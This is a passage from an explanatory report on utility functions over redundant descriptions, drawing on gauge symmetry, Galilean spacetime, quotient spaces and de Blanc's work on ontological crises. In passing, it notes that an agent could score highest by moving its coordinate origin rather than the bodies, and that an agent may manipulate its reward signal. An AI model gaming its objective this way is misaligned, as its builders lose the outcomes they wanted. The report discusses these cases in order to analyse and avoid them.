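# Utility functions on redundant descriptions: quotients, gauge fixing and sophistication

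## What it means for a utility function to depend on redundant description

A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, and a higher number marks an outcome that an agent prefers or ought to prefer. Expected utility theory uses these numbers to compare acts. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where the weight of each outcome is the probability that the act leads to it. If act a leads to outcome x with probability p(x | a), then

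EU(a) = Σₓ p(x | a) U(x).

A utility function takes outcomes in some written form, such as a list of coordinates, the values of a field, or the states of a computer model. Such a description can contain more than the situation does. For instance, a list of positions has an origin, which usually corresponds to nothing in the situation itself. A utility function on such lists can still respond to the choice of origin. It then depends on redundant description, meaning that it assigns different numbers to two descriptions of the same situation.

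Philosophers of physics call the extra content *surplus structure*, Michael Redhead's term. Berghofer, François and colleagues report his definition in *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021): if a theory uses a mathematical structure M to represent a physical structure P, and P matches only a part M′ of M, the surplus is the part of M outside M′. They note that if the term is understood broadly, even the use of coordinates counts, and that every physical theory has some surplus.

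Electric potential is a less obvious case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) describes James Clerk Maxwell's interpretation of an experiment by Michael Faraday. When the outside of a closed metal vessel is charged, the potential of the bodies inside rises with that of the vessel, but nothing happens to them, whereas a rise in temperature would burn them. Maxwell concluded that there was no reason to regard the potential as a physical state. A utility function for the vessel's contents that rewarded low potential would fall whenever someone charged the vessel, even though its contents had not changed. Maxwell also observed that if a conductor runs from the earth through a hole in the vessel, charging the vessel changes the relation between the bodies and that conductor. The value of the potential taken alone is therefore redundant, but differences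 in potential between things can be physical.

### Orbits and invariance

Let X be a set of descriptions and U a function from X to the real numbers. For two labelled bodies on a line, for example, a description is a pair (x₁, x₂) of positions relative to some origin. Suppose the origin is arbitrary, so the situation consists only of how far the second body lies to the right or left of the first. Adding the same number t to both coordinates changes the description but not the situation.

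Shifts of this kind form a *group* G. One of them does nothing, each has an inverse that undoes it, and applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single shift. These properties correspond to those of the relation "describes the same situation as", which is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The group acts on X, with each g in G sending a description x to a description gx. The *orbit* of x is the set of all descriptions gx for g in G. The *stabiliser* of x is the set of all g in G for which gx = x.

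The orbit of (0, 3) contains every pair whose second entry exceeds its first by 3, such as (1, 4) and (−2, 1). The stabiliser of (0, 3) contains only the shift by zero. If left and right are also a matter of convention, G contains reflections of the line too. The stabiliser of (3, 3), which describes both bodies in one place, then contains two transformations, the shift by zero and the reflection about the point 3. The stabiliser of (0, 3) is still trivial.

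A utility function is *invariant* if U(gx) = U(x) for every x in X and every g in G. The function U(x) = −(x₂ − x₁)², which rewards having the bodies close together, is invariant. The function V(x) = −x₁², which rewards having the first body near the origin, is not invariant, because V(0, 3) is 0 and V(2, 5) is −4 even though both pairs describe bodies 3 units apart.

This failure can change which act an agent chooses. Suppose that act A leaves the bodies 3 units apart and act B leaves them 1 unit apart, with the outcomes written as (0, 3) and (2, 3). V gives 0 to A and −4 to B, so it ranks A higher. If the origin is moved two units to the right, the same outcomes become (−2, 1) and (0, 1). V then gives −4 to A and 0 to B, so it ranks B higher, although neither outcome has changed. An agent that maximises V and is free to choose its coordinates can even reach the highest possible score without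 moving either body, by placing the origin at the first body.

People do care where things are, but usually relative to something else. If they want the vase to stand near the wall, the description has left out the wall. If we add the wall's position w, the utility function becomes −(x₁ − w)², which is invariant because a shift of origin changes x₁ and w by the same amount. Many utility functions that seem to depend on surplus structure probably depend instead on position relative to an object the description omits.

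Invariance can also be stated in terms of orbits, and much of what follows relies on this formulation. Let X/G be the set of orbits, and let π be the map that sends each description to its orbit. A utility function u on X is invariant exactly when u = v∘π for a unique function v on X/G.

- Start with any function Ū on orbits and set U(x) = Ū(π(x)). Since x and gx lie in the same orbit, π(gx) = π(x), and so U(gx) = U(x).
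- Start instead with an invariant U. For each orbit, choose any member x and set Ū(π(x)) = U(x). The choice makes no difference, because any other member is gx for some g and U(gx) = U(x). Every orbit has a member, so U fixes Ū completely.

In the example, the difference d = x₂ − x₁ specifies an orbit, so the invariant utilities are exactly the functions of d. If reflections also count as redundant, the invariant utilities are the functions of |d|, a smaller class. The expected value of an invariant utility depends only on the total probability of each orbit, not on how that probability is spread over the descriptions within it.

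*Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing* (Wallace, 2024) contains a related definition for physical fields. Wallace defines a descriptor as any map from fields to some other space. A descriptor is gauge-invariant if it takes equal values on fields related by a gauge transformation, and complete if it takes equal values only on such fields. A utility function is a descriptor whose values are real numbers. It should be gauge-invariant, but it need not be complete, since an agent may be indifferent between situations that really differ.

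The condition U(gx) = U(x) requires utility to stay the same when the description changes from x to gx, with the numerical scale held fixed. It is separate from the familiar freedom to replace U with aU + b, where a is positive, which changes the utility numbers without changing the descriptions or the ranking of acts.

### An agent that replaces its model of the world

For values, the problem becomes practical when an agent replaces its model of its environment. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model with its states and entities. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms through temperature. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not refer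 to atoms, leaving the old function with nothing to apply to. A similar gap appears in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where a specification such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" may match no variable in the model the agent learns.

An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own percepts, whose format never changes, as Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent AIXI does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, one the agent may try to manipulate.

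His own method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action a, a matrix Tᵃ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state. Given an old model O₀ and a new model O₁, he looks for a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state j then receives the utility Σᵢ φᵢⱼU(i), the average utility of the old states weighted by these probabilities. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. He also wants it to be an isomorphism, an exact structure-preserving match, if the models are isomorphic, and nearly one if they are nearly isomorphic.

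To turn this into something a computer can search for, he adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. To predict what action a does in the new model, translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with ψ. The product ψT₀ᵃφ should come close to T₁ᵃ, and likewise in the other direction. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will sense. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

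Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D adds up, column by column, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero only when the two agree. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal account, since the matrix sizes do not fit in the formula he displays.)

In his one worked example, an agent believes it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five squares. A simple hill-climbing search from random starting points found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second square with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and the middle square with the old second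 or third with about equal probability. As hoped, the translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere.

This result is encouraging, but the example is an easy one because the two ends produce distinctive sensations and the goal is at one of them. De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the initial information. That overstates the recovery for the middle square, which a round trip through the old model returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. He acknowledges that the method is "of an ad-hoc character" and intractable for large models, and he leaves the step from classical to quantum physics unsolved.

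His demand that labels should not matter is an invariance condition, although he does not phrase it in terms of groups. The names of a model's states are redundant, and the quantity he minimises keeps its value under any renaming. Minimising it does not always determine the translated utility. For example, the old model may have two hidden states that produce the same sensation and that no action connects, and the new model may be exactly like it. The quantity is then zero, its minimum, both for the map that matches each state with its namesake and for the map that swaps them. If U gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other, the two maps yield opposite utilities, and the criterion does not favour either. The ambiguity disappears exactly when U is invariant under the swap. The structure of the model does not determine whether the two states are one situation under two names or two situations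 that the agent cannot tell apart.

More recent work has made the idea of translation more exact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a map λ into a space of feature vectors, and defines a linear translation from another ontology λ̂ to λ as a linear map Ψ with Ψ∘λ̂ = λ. This has the same form as U = Ū∘π above. If λ̂ maps two inputs to the same vector, λ must do so too, or no translation exists. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions which guarantee that one agent's latent variables, the unobserved quantities in its model, are a function of another agent's, even if the two agents' models agree only on their predictions about what both can observe. These results help translate a utility function into a vocabulary that has at least the distinctions the function uses. They do not help when the function varies where the new vocabulary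 has only one value, as V does on the line.

### Three ways of handling redundancy

Physicists and philosophers of physics have three main ways of dealing with redundant descriptions. There seems to be no published work that applies all three to utility functions, so this report constructs those applications from the definitions above. Only the claims about physics, philosophy and machine learning are based on published work.

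Quotienting treats each orbit as a single point and defines the utility function on those points. Wallace regards the quotient as the true space of classical fields but finds it hard to calculate with or interpret physically. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) also says that explicitly reducing to the smaller space is often a bad idea.

Gauge fixing keeps the original descriptions, uses a rule to pick exactly one from each orbit, and evaluates the utility function on it. If the function is not already invariant, the value of a situation depends partly on the rule. For example, with V(x) = −x₁², a rule that puts the first body at the origin gives every situation the value 0, while a rule that puts the origin halfway between the bodies gives −d²/4, where d is the distance between them.

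Sophistication, which takes its name from Dewar's *Sophistication about Symmetries* (2019), keeps all the descriptions and treats those related by a symmetry as isomorphic, and hence as representing the same situation. Gomes, in *Making Symmetry Explicit* (2026), compares this to a globe, which shows the same geography however it is turned. Whether sophistication really differs from quotienting is disputed. Bradley and Weatherall, in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025), argue that there is no physically or philosophically important distinction between reduction and the main version of sophistication.

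## Which transformations count as redundancy

Calling a utility function invariant means little without specifying which transformations belong to the group G. For two bodies on a line, it was enough to assume that the origin is arbitrary. A physical theory has many more candidate transformations, and physicists and philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about which of them change only the description. The argument began with the question of whether a body can be at rest absolutely or only relative to something else.

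### From absolute space to Galilean spacetime

Isaac Newton held in the *Principia* that places in space persist through time, so a body is either at absolute rest or moving, whatever the bodies around it are doing. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that nobody could detect the difference. If every body in the universe had the same extra velocity, the distances between bodies would change exactly as they do now. Weatherall (2017), in *Classical Spacetime Structure*, distinguishes this kinematic shift from the static shift, which moves everything by a fixed distance. He also points out that Newton understood the difficulty, having proved the relevant result as Corollary V to his laws of motion.

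Newton therefore could not determine from his laws which bodies are at rest. He added the hypothesis that the centre of the system of the world is immovable, and inferred that the centre of gravity of the solar system is at rest. Saunders (2013), in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, reads this as a convention, since the laws imply only that the centre of gravity is either at rest or moving uniformly in a straight line.

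The modern remedy is Galilean spacetime, which Howard Stein brought into the philosophical debate in 1967. Its points are events, each a location in both space and time. Any two events are separated by a definite duration, and simultaneous events are also separated by a definite distance. Events at different times have no such distance, so there is no fact about whether "here" now is the same place as "here" five minutes ago. But there is still a fact about which paths through spacetime are straight. Bodies free of forces follow straight paths, and a body whose path bends is accelerating. Newtonian spacetime adds to this structure a preferred direction through time that marks absolute rest.

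Leaving aside mirror reflections and the reversal of time, the transformations that preserve Galilean spacetime have the form

x → Rx + ut + d,  t → t + s,

where R is a rotation, u a constant velocity, d a displacement and s a shift in time. Ten numbers specify such a transformation. Newtonian spacetime allows only those with u = 0, which seven numbers specify. The transformations with u different from zero are *boosts*. Under the full group, as Saunders notes, absolute positions and velocities vary. Time intervals, distances at an instant, and the magnitudes of relative velocities and of accelerations do not.

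Leibniz wanted to remove more structure. On one reconstruction of his view, all motion is relative, so spacetime has durations between events and distances between simultaneous events, but no straight paths. Newton argued against this with a rotating bucket of water. The water's surface curves, and on his theory it would curve even if the universe contained nothing else. Rotation is a kind of acceleration, so, as Weatherall explains, the bucket supports absolute acceleration but does not refute Leibniz's argument against absolute velocity.

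John Earman drew a general lesson from such cases in 1989. Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, reports it as a requirement that the symmetries of the laws and the symmetries of spacetime match. It amounts to two principles:

- Every spacetime transformation that is a symmetry of the laws should be a symmetry of spacetime. Otherwise the theory contains unnecessary geometric structure.
- Every symmetry of spacetime should be a symmetry of the laws. Otherwise the laws rely on some structure that the theorist has not admitted to.

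Newtonian spacetime has unnecessary structure, because boosts preserve the laws but not its standard of rest. Leibnizian spacetime has too little structure. A rotation whose angle changes with time preserves all its durations and distances but turns a still bucket into a spinning one, and the two behave differently under the laws.

### A preference that depends on the frame

Suppose an agent wants to minimize the total kinetic energy of two bodies, ½m₁v₁² + ½m₂v₂². The bodies have masses 1 and 3 and move along a line. In outcome A their velocities are 4 and 0, so the energy is 8. In outcome B their velocities are 3 and 2, so the energy is 4.5 + 6 = 10.5, and the agent prefers A.

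A boost of −2 describes the same outcomes from a frame moving at velocity 2. The velocities in A become 2 and −2, and the energy is again 8. The velocities in B become 1 and 0, and the energy is 0.5. The agent now prefers B, although neither outcome has changed.

A boost by w changes the total energy from K to K + wP + ½Mw², where P is the total momentum and M the total mass. The momentum is 4 in A and 9 in B, so B's energy exceeds A's by 2.5 + 5w. The preference reverses when w is below −½.

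The ranking reverses only because A and B differ in total momentum. Suppose the bodies in A collide and stick together. Each then has velocity 1, and their total kinetic energy is 2, which is 6 less than before the collision. The decrease is the same in every frame because an isolated pair of bodies conserves its total momentum. An agent that can affect only what happens between the two bodies could therefore minimise total kinetic energy and get the same ranking in every frame, even though its utility function is not invariant. A and B can be alternatives only if something outside the pair can change the pair's total momentum.

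One way to repair the utility function is to measure energy relative to the centre of mass. This energy is

½ · m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · (v₁ − v₂)²,

which is 6 in A and 0.375 in B, whatever the frame. It is the energy the bodies would lose if they collided and stuck, so it suits an agent worried about their hitting each other. That agent prefers B. But perhaps the agent was worried about their hitting the ground, and the ground was at rest in the original frame. Measured relative to the ground, the energies are 8 and 10.5 in every frame, and the agent prefers A. Both replacements are invariant, and they rank the outcomes in opposite ways. The symmetry shows that the original function needs repair, but choosing between the repairs requires knowing what the agent cared about.

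### Whether acceleration is redundant too

Galilean spacetime may still contain too much structure. By Newton's Corollary VI, bodies that all undergo the same additional acceleration in the same direction move relative to one another as they would have without it. This looks very similar to the result that counted against absolute velocity.

Saunders accepts the parallel. He would also count every shift x → x + a(t) as redundant, where a may vary with time in any way. This leaves a standard of rotation, so Newton's bucket argument still works, but no general distinction between accelerated and unaccelerated motion. Saunders argues partly that Newton's methods never needed that distinction. Newton treated the centre of mass of the solar system as unaccelerated, although the solar system falls freely under the gravity of everything else. His calculations still worked, as Corollary VI implies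 they should. Philosophers call the resulting structure Maxwellian, Newton–Huygens or Maxwell–Huygens spacetime.

Weatherall cautions that anyone who adopts Saunders's proposal, which makes acceleration relative, must revise what force means. In Newton's physics a body either experiences a force or it does not, so force is absolute. The second law sets force equal to mass times acceleration, and if acceleration is relative while force is absolute, the law equates things of different kinds.

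Eleanor Knox responds differently in *Newtonian Spacetime Structure in Light of the Equivalence Principle* (2014). She argues that the best setting for Newtonian gravity is the curved spacetime of Newton–Cartan theory, in which freely falling bodies count as unaccelerated and the ordinary gravitational field is itself a gauge quantity. Weatherall's *Maxwell-Huygens, Newton-Cartan, and Saunders-Knox Spacetimes* (2015) shows how closely the two proposals connect. A single model of Newton–Cartan theory corresponds to many models of ordinary Newtonian gravity, which differ in how they divide the same motions into unaccelerated motion and the effect of gravity. The only standard of motion these models share is one of rotation. Conversely, a Maxwellian spacetime together with the paths that bodies may follow determines a unique Newton–Cartan spacetime. The debate continues in March's *On coordinate-based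 and coordinate-free approaches to Maxwellian spacetime* (2025), which further clarifies how the various formulations relate to one another.

Enlarging the group leaves fewer quantities that a utility function may depend on. The table gives examples, and each row includes the transformations from the rows above it.

| Spacetime | Transformations added | Total kinetic energy | Size of the centre of mass's acceleration | Energy relative to the centre of mass | Distance between bodies |
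|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian | fixed rotations, shifts in place and time | invariant | invariant | invariant | invariant |
| Galilean | boosts | varies | invariant | invariant | invariant |
| Maxwellian | shifts that change with time | varies | varies | invariant | invariant |
| Leibnizian | rotations that change with time | varies | varies | varies | invariant |

Energy relative to the centre of mass fails in the Leibnizian row because two bodies circling each other at a fixed distance are at rest in a frame that rotates with them. An agent that wants a pair of bodies to accelerate as little as possible has an acceptable utility function in Galilean spacetime but not in Maxwellian spacetime.

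### Maps from solutions to solutions

A theory's solutions are the histories its laws allow. Belot shows that we can't count every transformation that turns solutions into solutions as redundant, although these cases suggest that general rule. For any two solutions, the map that swaps them and leaves every other solution alone turns solutions into solutions, so the rule would make any two solutions descriptions of the same situation. All solutions would then form one orbit, and only constant utility functions would be invariant.

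Requiring the map to be smooth hardly narrows down which transformations count as redundancy. In Belot's example of three gravitating bodies with different masses, the solutions form an eighteen-dimensional space, and for any two solutions, some smooth map of that space onto itself carries one to the other.

A more restrictive definition counts only *classical symmetries*, which come from smooth transformations of the theory's own variables, such as time and position, and take solutions to solutions. For Newtonian particles this usually gives the expected answer, that two solutions are related just when the particles go through the same sequence of relative distances. It gives a bad answer for a weight on a spring. In suitable units the weight's displacement x from its resting point obeys x″ = −x. If x(t) is a solution, so is x(t) + c sin t for any number c. This transformation is smooth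 and acts directly on the variables, so it counts as a classical symmetry, but it can turn a weight that hangs still into one that bobs up and down. These motions differ physically, not just in how they are described, so an agent can reasonably prefer one to the other.

Belot considers several more elaborate definitions and concludes that none of them picks out exactly the solutions that represent the same situations. Murgueitio Ramírez (2026) draws a distinction in *Implicit and Formal Symmetries* that helps explain why. Some symmetries are invertible maps from solutions to solutions, while others reflect that the same equation can model a system in many frames. A boost of an isolated system is both. The spring transformation moves the weight but not the hook the spring hangs from, so it is not a change of frame.

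Which transformations count as redundancy also depends on how a theory is formulated. Pitts (2018), in *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection*, describes how physicists add gauge freedom on purpose. Proca's theory of electromagnetism with a massive photon uses four fields and has no gauge freedom. Stueckelberg's version makes the same predictions but adds a fifth field and a gauge symmetry that compensates for it. The amount of redundancy in massive electromagnetism is therefore defined only for a given formulation. A utility function written for Proca's four fields has to be translated into Stueckelberg's five before anyone can test whether it is invariant under his gauge group.

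### What no measurement could reveal

The still weight and the bobbing weight look different, so an obvious amendment is to require that redundant transformations preserve what people can observe. Jenann Ismael and Bas van Fraassen proposed a version of this. According to Read and Møller-Nielsen's *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, the proposal counts a symmetry of the laws as a sign of superfluous structure when it also preserves qualitative features, which people can tell apart directly by colour, texture, smell and the like.

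Read and Møller-Nielsen object that many measurable differences are not qualitative in this sense. For instance, radon is a radioactive gas without colour or smell, so if nobody has a detector and nobody has yet fallen ill, a house with a little radon is qualitatively like a house with none. A utility function must be free to prefer the house without radon, so the test for redundancy has to be whether any measurement could detect the difference. Jacobs (2021), in *Symmetries as a Guide to the Structure of Physical Quantities*, similarly considers only symmetries that relate empirically equivalent models.

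Shamik Dasgupta goes further and makes the preservation of appearances part of the definition of symmetry. He argues that we use symmetries to work out which physical features fix the observable data, so we cannot begin by defining symmetries as the transformations that preserve those features. Read and Møller-Nielsen reply that his kind of definition makes the concept of symmetry unnecessary. If symmetric models are observationally equivalent by definition, the advice to treat them as physically equivalent is only Ockham's razor, the rule against believing in more than the evidence requires.

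That charge seems to matter little for testing a utility function. The test needs a correct list of the differences that no measurement could reveal, whether or not the justification uses the word "symmetry". It matters more whose measurements count. If only the agent's present sensors count, two outcomes that affect them alike must have the same utility, and the agent ends up valuing its own percepts, as AIXI does. The standard has to be what the laws allow anyone to measure by any method. Corollary V meets that standard for boosts, given that every observation of bodies ultimately depends on their motions relative to one another.

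### Parts of the world and large gauge transformations

A boost of the whole universe changes nothing anyone could measure. An observer in the harbour can measure a boost of a ship, even though the passengers below deck cannot. Linnemann and Read, discussing Nicholas Teh's *The Philosophy of Symmetry* (2024), describe boosts like the ship's as symmetries that leave a subsystem unchanged in itself but not relative to its environment. The same formula can therefore express a redundancy or a real change, depending on whether the description covers everything or only a part. The two repairs of the kinetic-energy function gave different results for this reason, since one treats the two bodies as all there is and the other includes the ground as part of their environment.

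Gauge theories contain a sharper version of the distinction. In the theory of a charged field ψ and an electromagnetic potential A, a gauge transformation multiplies ψ at each point by a complex number of size 1, its phase factor, and adjusts A to compensate. Wallace calls such a transformation *small* if it satisfies two conditions:

- far away in space, the phase factor tends to 1, so the transformation tends to doing nothing;
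- one can deform the transformation smoothly into the one that does nothing, without ever breaking the condition at infinity.

He calls a transformation *boundary-preserving* if it respects any condition the theory imposes on the fields at infinity. All small transformations are boundary-preserving, and so are some *large* ones. For example, if ψ must vanish at infinity, multiplying it everywhere by the same phase factor other than 1 respects that condition, but the transformation is large because the factor does not tend to 1 at infinity.

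According to Wallace, physicists normally hold that small transformations only change how a field is described, while large boundary-preserving ones are physical symmetries, like the translations and rotations of Euclidean space. He assumes this view in the paper and defends it elsewhere. On this view, a utility function must be invariant under every small transformation, but not necessarily under every large one.

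The comparison with translations suggests using this permission carefully. Moving one system relative to another is a real change, but for Leibniz moving the whole universe was not. If the same holds for large gauge transformations, a utility function may change under one only because the transformation alters the system's relation to something beyond the boundary. It is then safer to include that other thing in the description, as with the vase and the wall, and ask whether transforming both together makes any difference.

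### Whether a symmetry is enough

Suppose the laws have a symmetry and no measurement could detect what it changes. Thomas Møller-Nielsen distinguishes two views of what we may conclude. On the *interpretational* view, we may conclude at once that models related by the symmetry represent the same situation. On the *motivational* view, the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a clearer account of the world that explains what the models have in common, and we may treat them as equivalent only after we have found it.

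Ehrenfels (2025), in *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, lists Saunders, Dewar and Wallace among those who hold some form of the interpretational view, and defends a moderate motivational view himself. His main illustration is the history of absolute velocity. Leibniz and his allies said that only relative distances are real, but they could not build a theory on that basis that reproduced Newton's predictions, and Newton's bucket experiment seemed to show that nobody could. A coherent account of a world with Newtonian motions and no absolute velocities became possible only with the idea of spacetime. Ehrenfels argues that anyone who had treated models that differ only by a boost as equivalent in 1700 would have given up Newton's explanations without a replacement. Earman called a similar approach a "cheap instrumentalist rip-off", a remark quoted by Jacobs (2022) in *Invariance, Intrinsicality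 and Perspicuity*.

Motivationalists disagree about how much clarity to require. It might be enough to say what the symmetric models are about, for example that only the distances between particles are real. Jacobs argues that the mathematics should also represent those things directly. Electromagnetism without charged quantum fields, for instance, should be written in terms of the field strength. It would not be enough to calculate the field strength from a redundant potential and declare that only the field strength is real. Jacobs also reports an opposing reply from Wallace, that mathematics has powerful general methods for subtracting structure from a theory. If so, there is less reason to fear that no better theory exists.

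This dispute matters less for utility functions than for metaphysics, because checking that U(gx) = U(x) requires only the group. Somebody in 1700 could have verified that energy relative to the centre of mass stays the same under boosts without the concept of spacetime, and would have been right to prefer it to total kinetic energy for an isolated pair. The motivational view is more helpful for judging whether one has the right group. If that person had relied on Leibniz's picture, on which only distances are real, the group would have included rotations that change with time. An invariant utility function could then not have distinguished two balls circling each other on a cord from two balls at rest the same distance apart, although only the circling balls strain the cord. Conversely, if we leave a redundant transformation out of the group, the agent's choices can depend on a convention,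 as they did with total kinetic energy.

### Letting the utility function choose the group

None of these criteria refers to what the agent values. In hard cases, it is tempting to use those values and count a difference as redundant if the agent is indifferent to it.

If G were defined as the group of all one-to-one maps g of the descriptions onto themselves such that U(gx) = U(x) for all x, every utility function would pass the invariance test, because each would be tested against a group defined to preserve it. Even V(x) = −x₁², which rewards having the first body near an arbitrary origin, would pass. This definition would also merge situations that really differ, because the orbits of G would be the sets of equally good outcomes. For example, if an agent were indifferent between tea and coffee, having tea and having coffee would count as the same situation.

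The opposite inference, from a preference between two descriptions to a real difference between the situations they describe, also fails. Someone may prefer that the universe be at absolute rest. Whether or not such a preference could be rational, it is not evidence that absolute rest exists. Dasgupta's worry about the order of justification applies to both inferences. We want to use the group to judge the utility function, so we cannot use the utility function to decide which transformations belong in the group.

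An agent's values can legitimately affect the group indirectly, by determining what the description should include. If an agent cares how hard two bodies will hit the ground, the ground belongs in the description. The laws alone then determine which transformations of the bodies and the ground together are redundant. This is not circular, because an agent with the opposite preferences about the same things would get the same group.

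De Blanc's method for replacing one model with another leaves open a harder case, in which two hidden states can be swapped without changing anything else in the model. If the old utility function assigns them different utilities, its designers may have known of a difference that the model leaves out, so it would make sense to ask them. The different utilities alone are weak evidence of a real difference, since people can distinguish between things that don't differ, as Newton probably did with rest and uniform motion.

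## Quotienting: defining utility on the space of orbits

The most direct way to keep redundancy from affecting utility is to define utility on orbits instead of descriptions. If we treat the quotient X/G only as a set, this has no drawbacks, since functions on it match the invariant utilities one to one and we don't have to choose an origin, a unit or an axis. Difficulties arise if we also want utility to be continuous or smooth, because X/G can be a much worse-behaved space than X.

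### Which orbits are close together

Continuity matters because agents measure things imprecisely. If U is continuous, a sufficiently accurate description of an outcome determines its utility as closely as we like. If U jumps at an outcome, no finite accuracy is enough there.

Whether a function on orbits is continuous depends on which orbits are close together. The standard choice is the *quotient topology*, in which a set of orbits is open exactly when the descriptions in those orbits together form an open set in X. (A set is open if it contains every point sufficiently close to any of its members.) A function Ū on orbits is therefore continuous exactly when the invariant utility U(x) = Ū(π(x)) is continuous on descriptions.

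For the two bodies on a line, the quotient by shifts is another line, with coordinate d = x₂ − x₁. If reflections are also redundant, the quotient is the half-line |d| ≥ 0. Its endpoint, d = 0, is the orbit where the bodies coincide. This is the only orbit whose descriptions have a non-trivial stabiliser.

*On Symplectic Reduction in Classical Mechanics* (Butterfield, 2005) gives a condition that rules out such ends. A group acts *freely* if every stabiliser is trivial. It acts *properly* if, whenever a sequence of descriptions xₙ and the sequence gₙxₙ both converge, some subsequence of the transformations gₙ converges to a member of the group. If a continuous group acts smoothly, freely and properly on a manifold, the quotient is also a manifold, so it looks like ordinary Euclidean space near each of its points. Shifts of the line act freely and properly. Reflections do not act freely, which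 is why the half-line has an end. If an action is not proper, the quotient can be much further from a manifold than the half-line is.

### When only constant utilities are continuous

Suppose a description is a list of n numbers and the unit of measurement is arbitrary, so that multiplying the whole list by a positive number λ gives another description of the same outcome. The orbits in Rⁿ are the origin by itself and the rays from it. Let U be a continuous, invariant utility function, and let x be any description. Then U(x) = U(λx) for every positive λ. As λ shrinks to zero, λx approaches the origin, so by continuity U(λx) approaches U(0). Therefore U(x) = U(0) for every x, which means U is constant and an agent with this utility function is indifferent between all outcomes.

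Under rescaling, every direction has its own orbit, but the origin lies in the closure of all of them, so the only open set of orbits containing the origin is the whole quotient. The quotient is therefore not *Hausdorff*, since in a Hausdorff space any two distinct points lie in open sets that do not overlap. Rescaling is also not proper, because if λₙ = 1/n, then λₙx converges to the origin, but λₙ converges to 0, which is not in the group. Butterfield mentions a more extreme case, in which all invertible n × n matrices act on Rⁿ and there are just two orbits, the origin and everything else.

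The usual remedy is to remove the origin. The quotient by rescaling is then the sphere of directions, and the continuous invariant utilities are the continuous functions of x/|x|. In two dimensions, an agent could have U(x) = x₁/|x|, which is highest when x points to the right. But if the outcome at the origin can occur, the agent still needs a value for it, and U will be discontinuous there whatever value we choose, because U is 1 on the right half of the horizontal axis and −1 on the left half. Even with the origin removed, small changes in x near it can change U a lot. The descriptions (ε, 0) and (−ε, 0) are 2ε apart, but their utilities differ by 2 however small ε is.

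It is often better to include the length ℓ of a ruler in the description. A change of unit then multiplies x and ℓ by the same number. Since ℓ is never zero, this action is free and proper. The quotient is all of Rⁿ, with coordinates x/ℓ, and the origin is an ordinary point. Rescaling therefore leaves only constant utilities when nothing in the situation sets a scale.

In a second example, two dials turn at rates 1 and √2, and their readings θ₁ and θ₂ are fractions of a full turn. Suppose the time at which they are read doesn't matter, so that (θ₁ + t, θ₂ + √2·t) describes the same situation as (θ₁, θ₂) for every t, ignoring whole turns. The possible pairs of readings form a torus. Because √2 is irrational, every orbit is dense in the torus, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to every point. A continuous utility that is constant on one orbit is therefore constant everywhere. Removing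 an orbit does not help here, because the remaining orbits are also dense.

Giving up continuity helps very little, because this flow is *ergodic*, so any measurable invariant function takes a single value except on a set of zero area. A discontinuous invariant utility can, for example, give 1 to a single orbit and 0 to the rest. But with any measurable invariant utility, if every act leaves the agent with a probability density over the readings, all its acts have the same expected utility. The agent could settle for approximate invariance instead. The quantity 5θ₂ − 7θ₁ changes by only about 0.07 of a turn per unit of time, so a smooth periodic function of it is nearly unaffected by small shifts, though not by large ones.

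### Relative configurations and shapes

Bodies in space raise the same issues. Following Belot, Butterfield describes the positions of N point particles by a list of 3N coordinates. A relationist about space holds that lists which differ only by a translation or rotation describe the same configuration. Six numbers specify a combined translation and rotation, so the quotient should have 3N − 6 dimensions.

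To make the quotient a manifold, Butterfield first removes symmetric configurations and collisions. A configuration is symmetric if, for example, all the particles lie on a line, since rotating them about that line changes nothing. In a collision, at least two particles coincide. Both kinds occupy zero volume in the space of configurations, but they can matter to an agent. Collisions are often what it most wants to avoid, and for three bodies the symmetric configurations include every exact eclipse. An agent that needs only continuity can keep both kinds, although smoothness may fail there. Translations and rotations act properly even on these configurations, so the quotient is Hausdorff and the distances between particles remain continuous on it.

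Julian Barbour also counts overall size as redundant, since there is no ruler outside the universe to measure it. The resulting quotient is *shape space*, which has 3N − 7 dimensions. For three particles it has two dimensions, and two angles of the triangle can specify the shape. Shrinking any configuration about its centre of mass brings it towards the total collision, in which all the particles coincide. By the rescaling argument, a continuous utility that depends only on shape and is also defined at the total collision must be constant.

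Without the total collision there is plenty to value. An agent that likes equilateral triangles could use

U = 4√3 · (area) / (sum of the squared side lengths),

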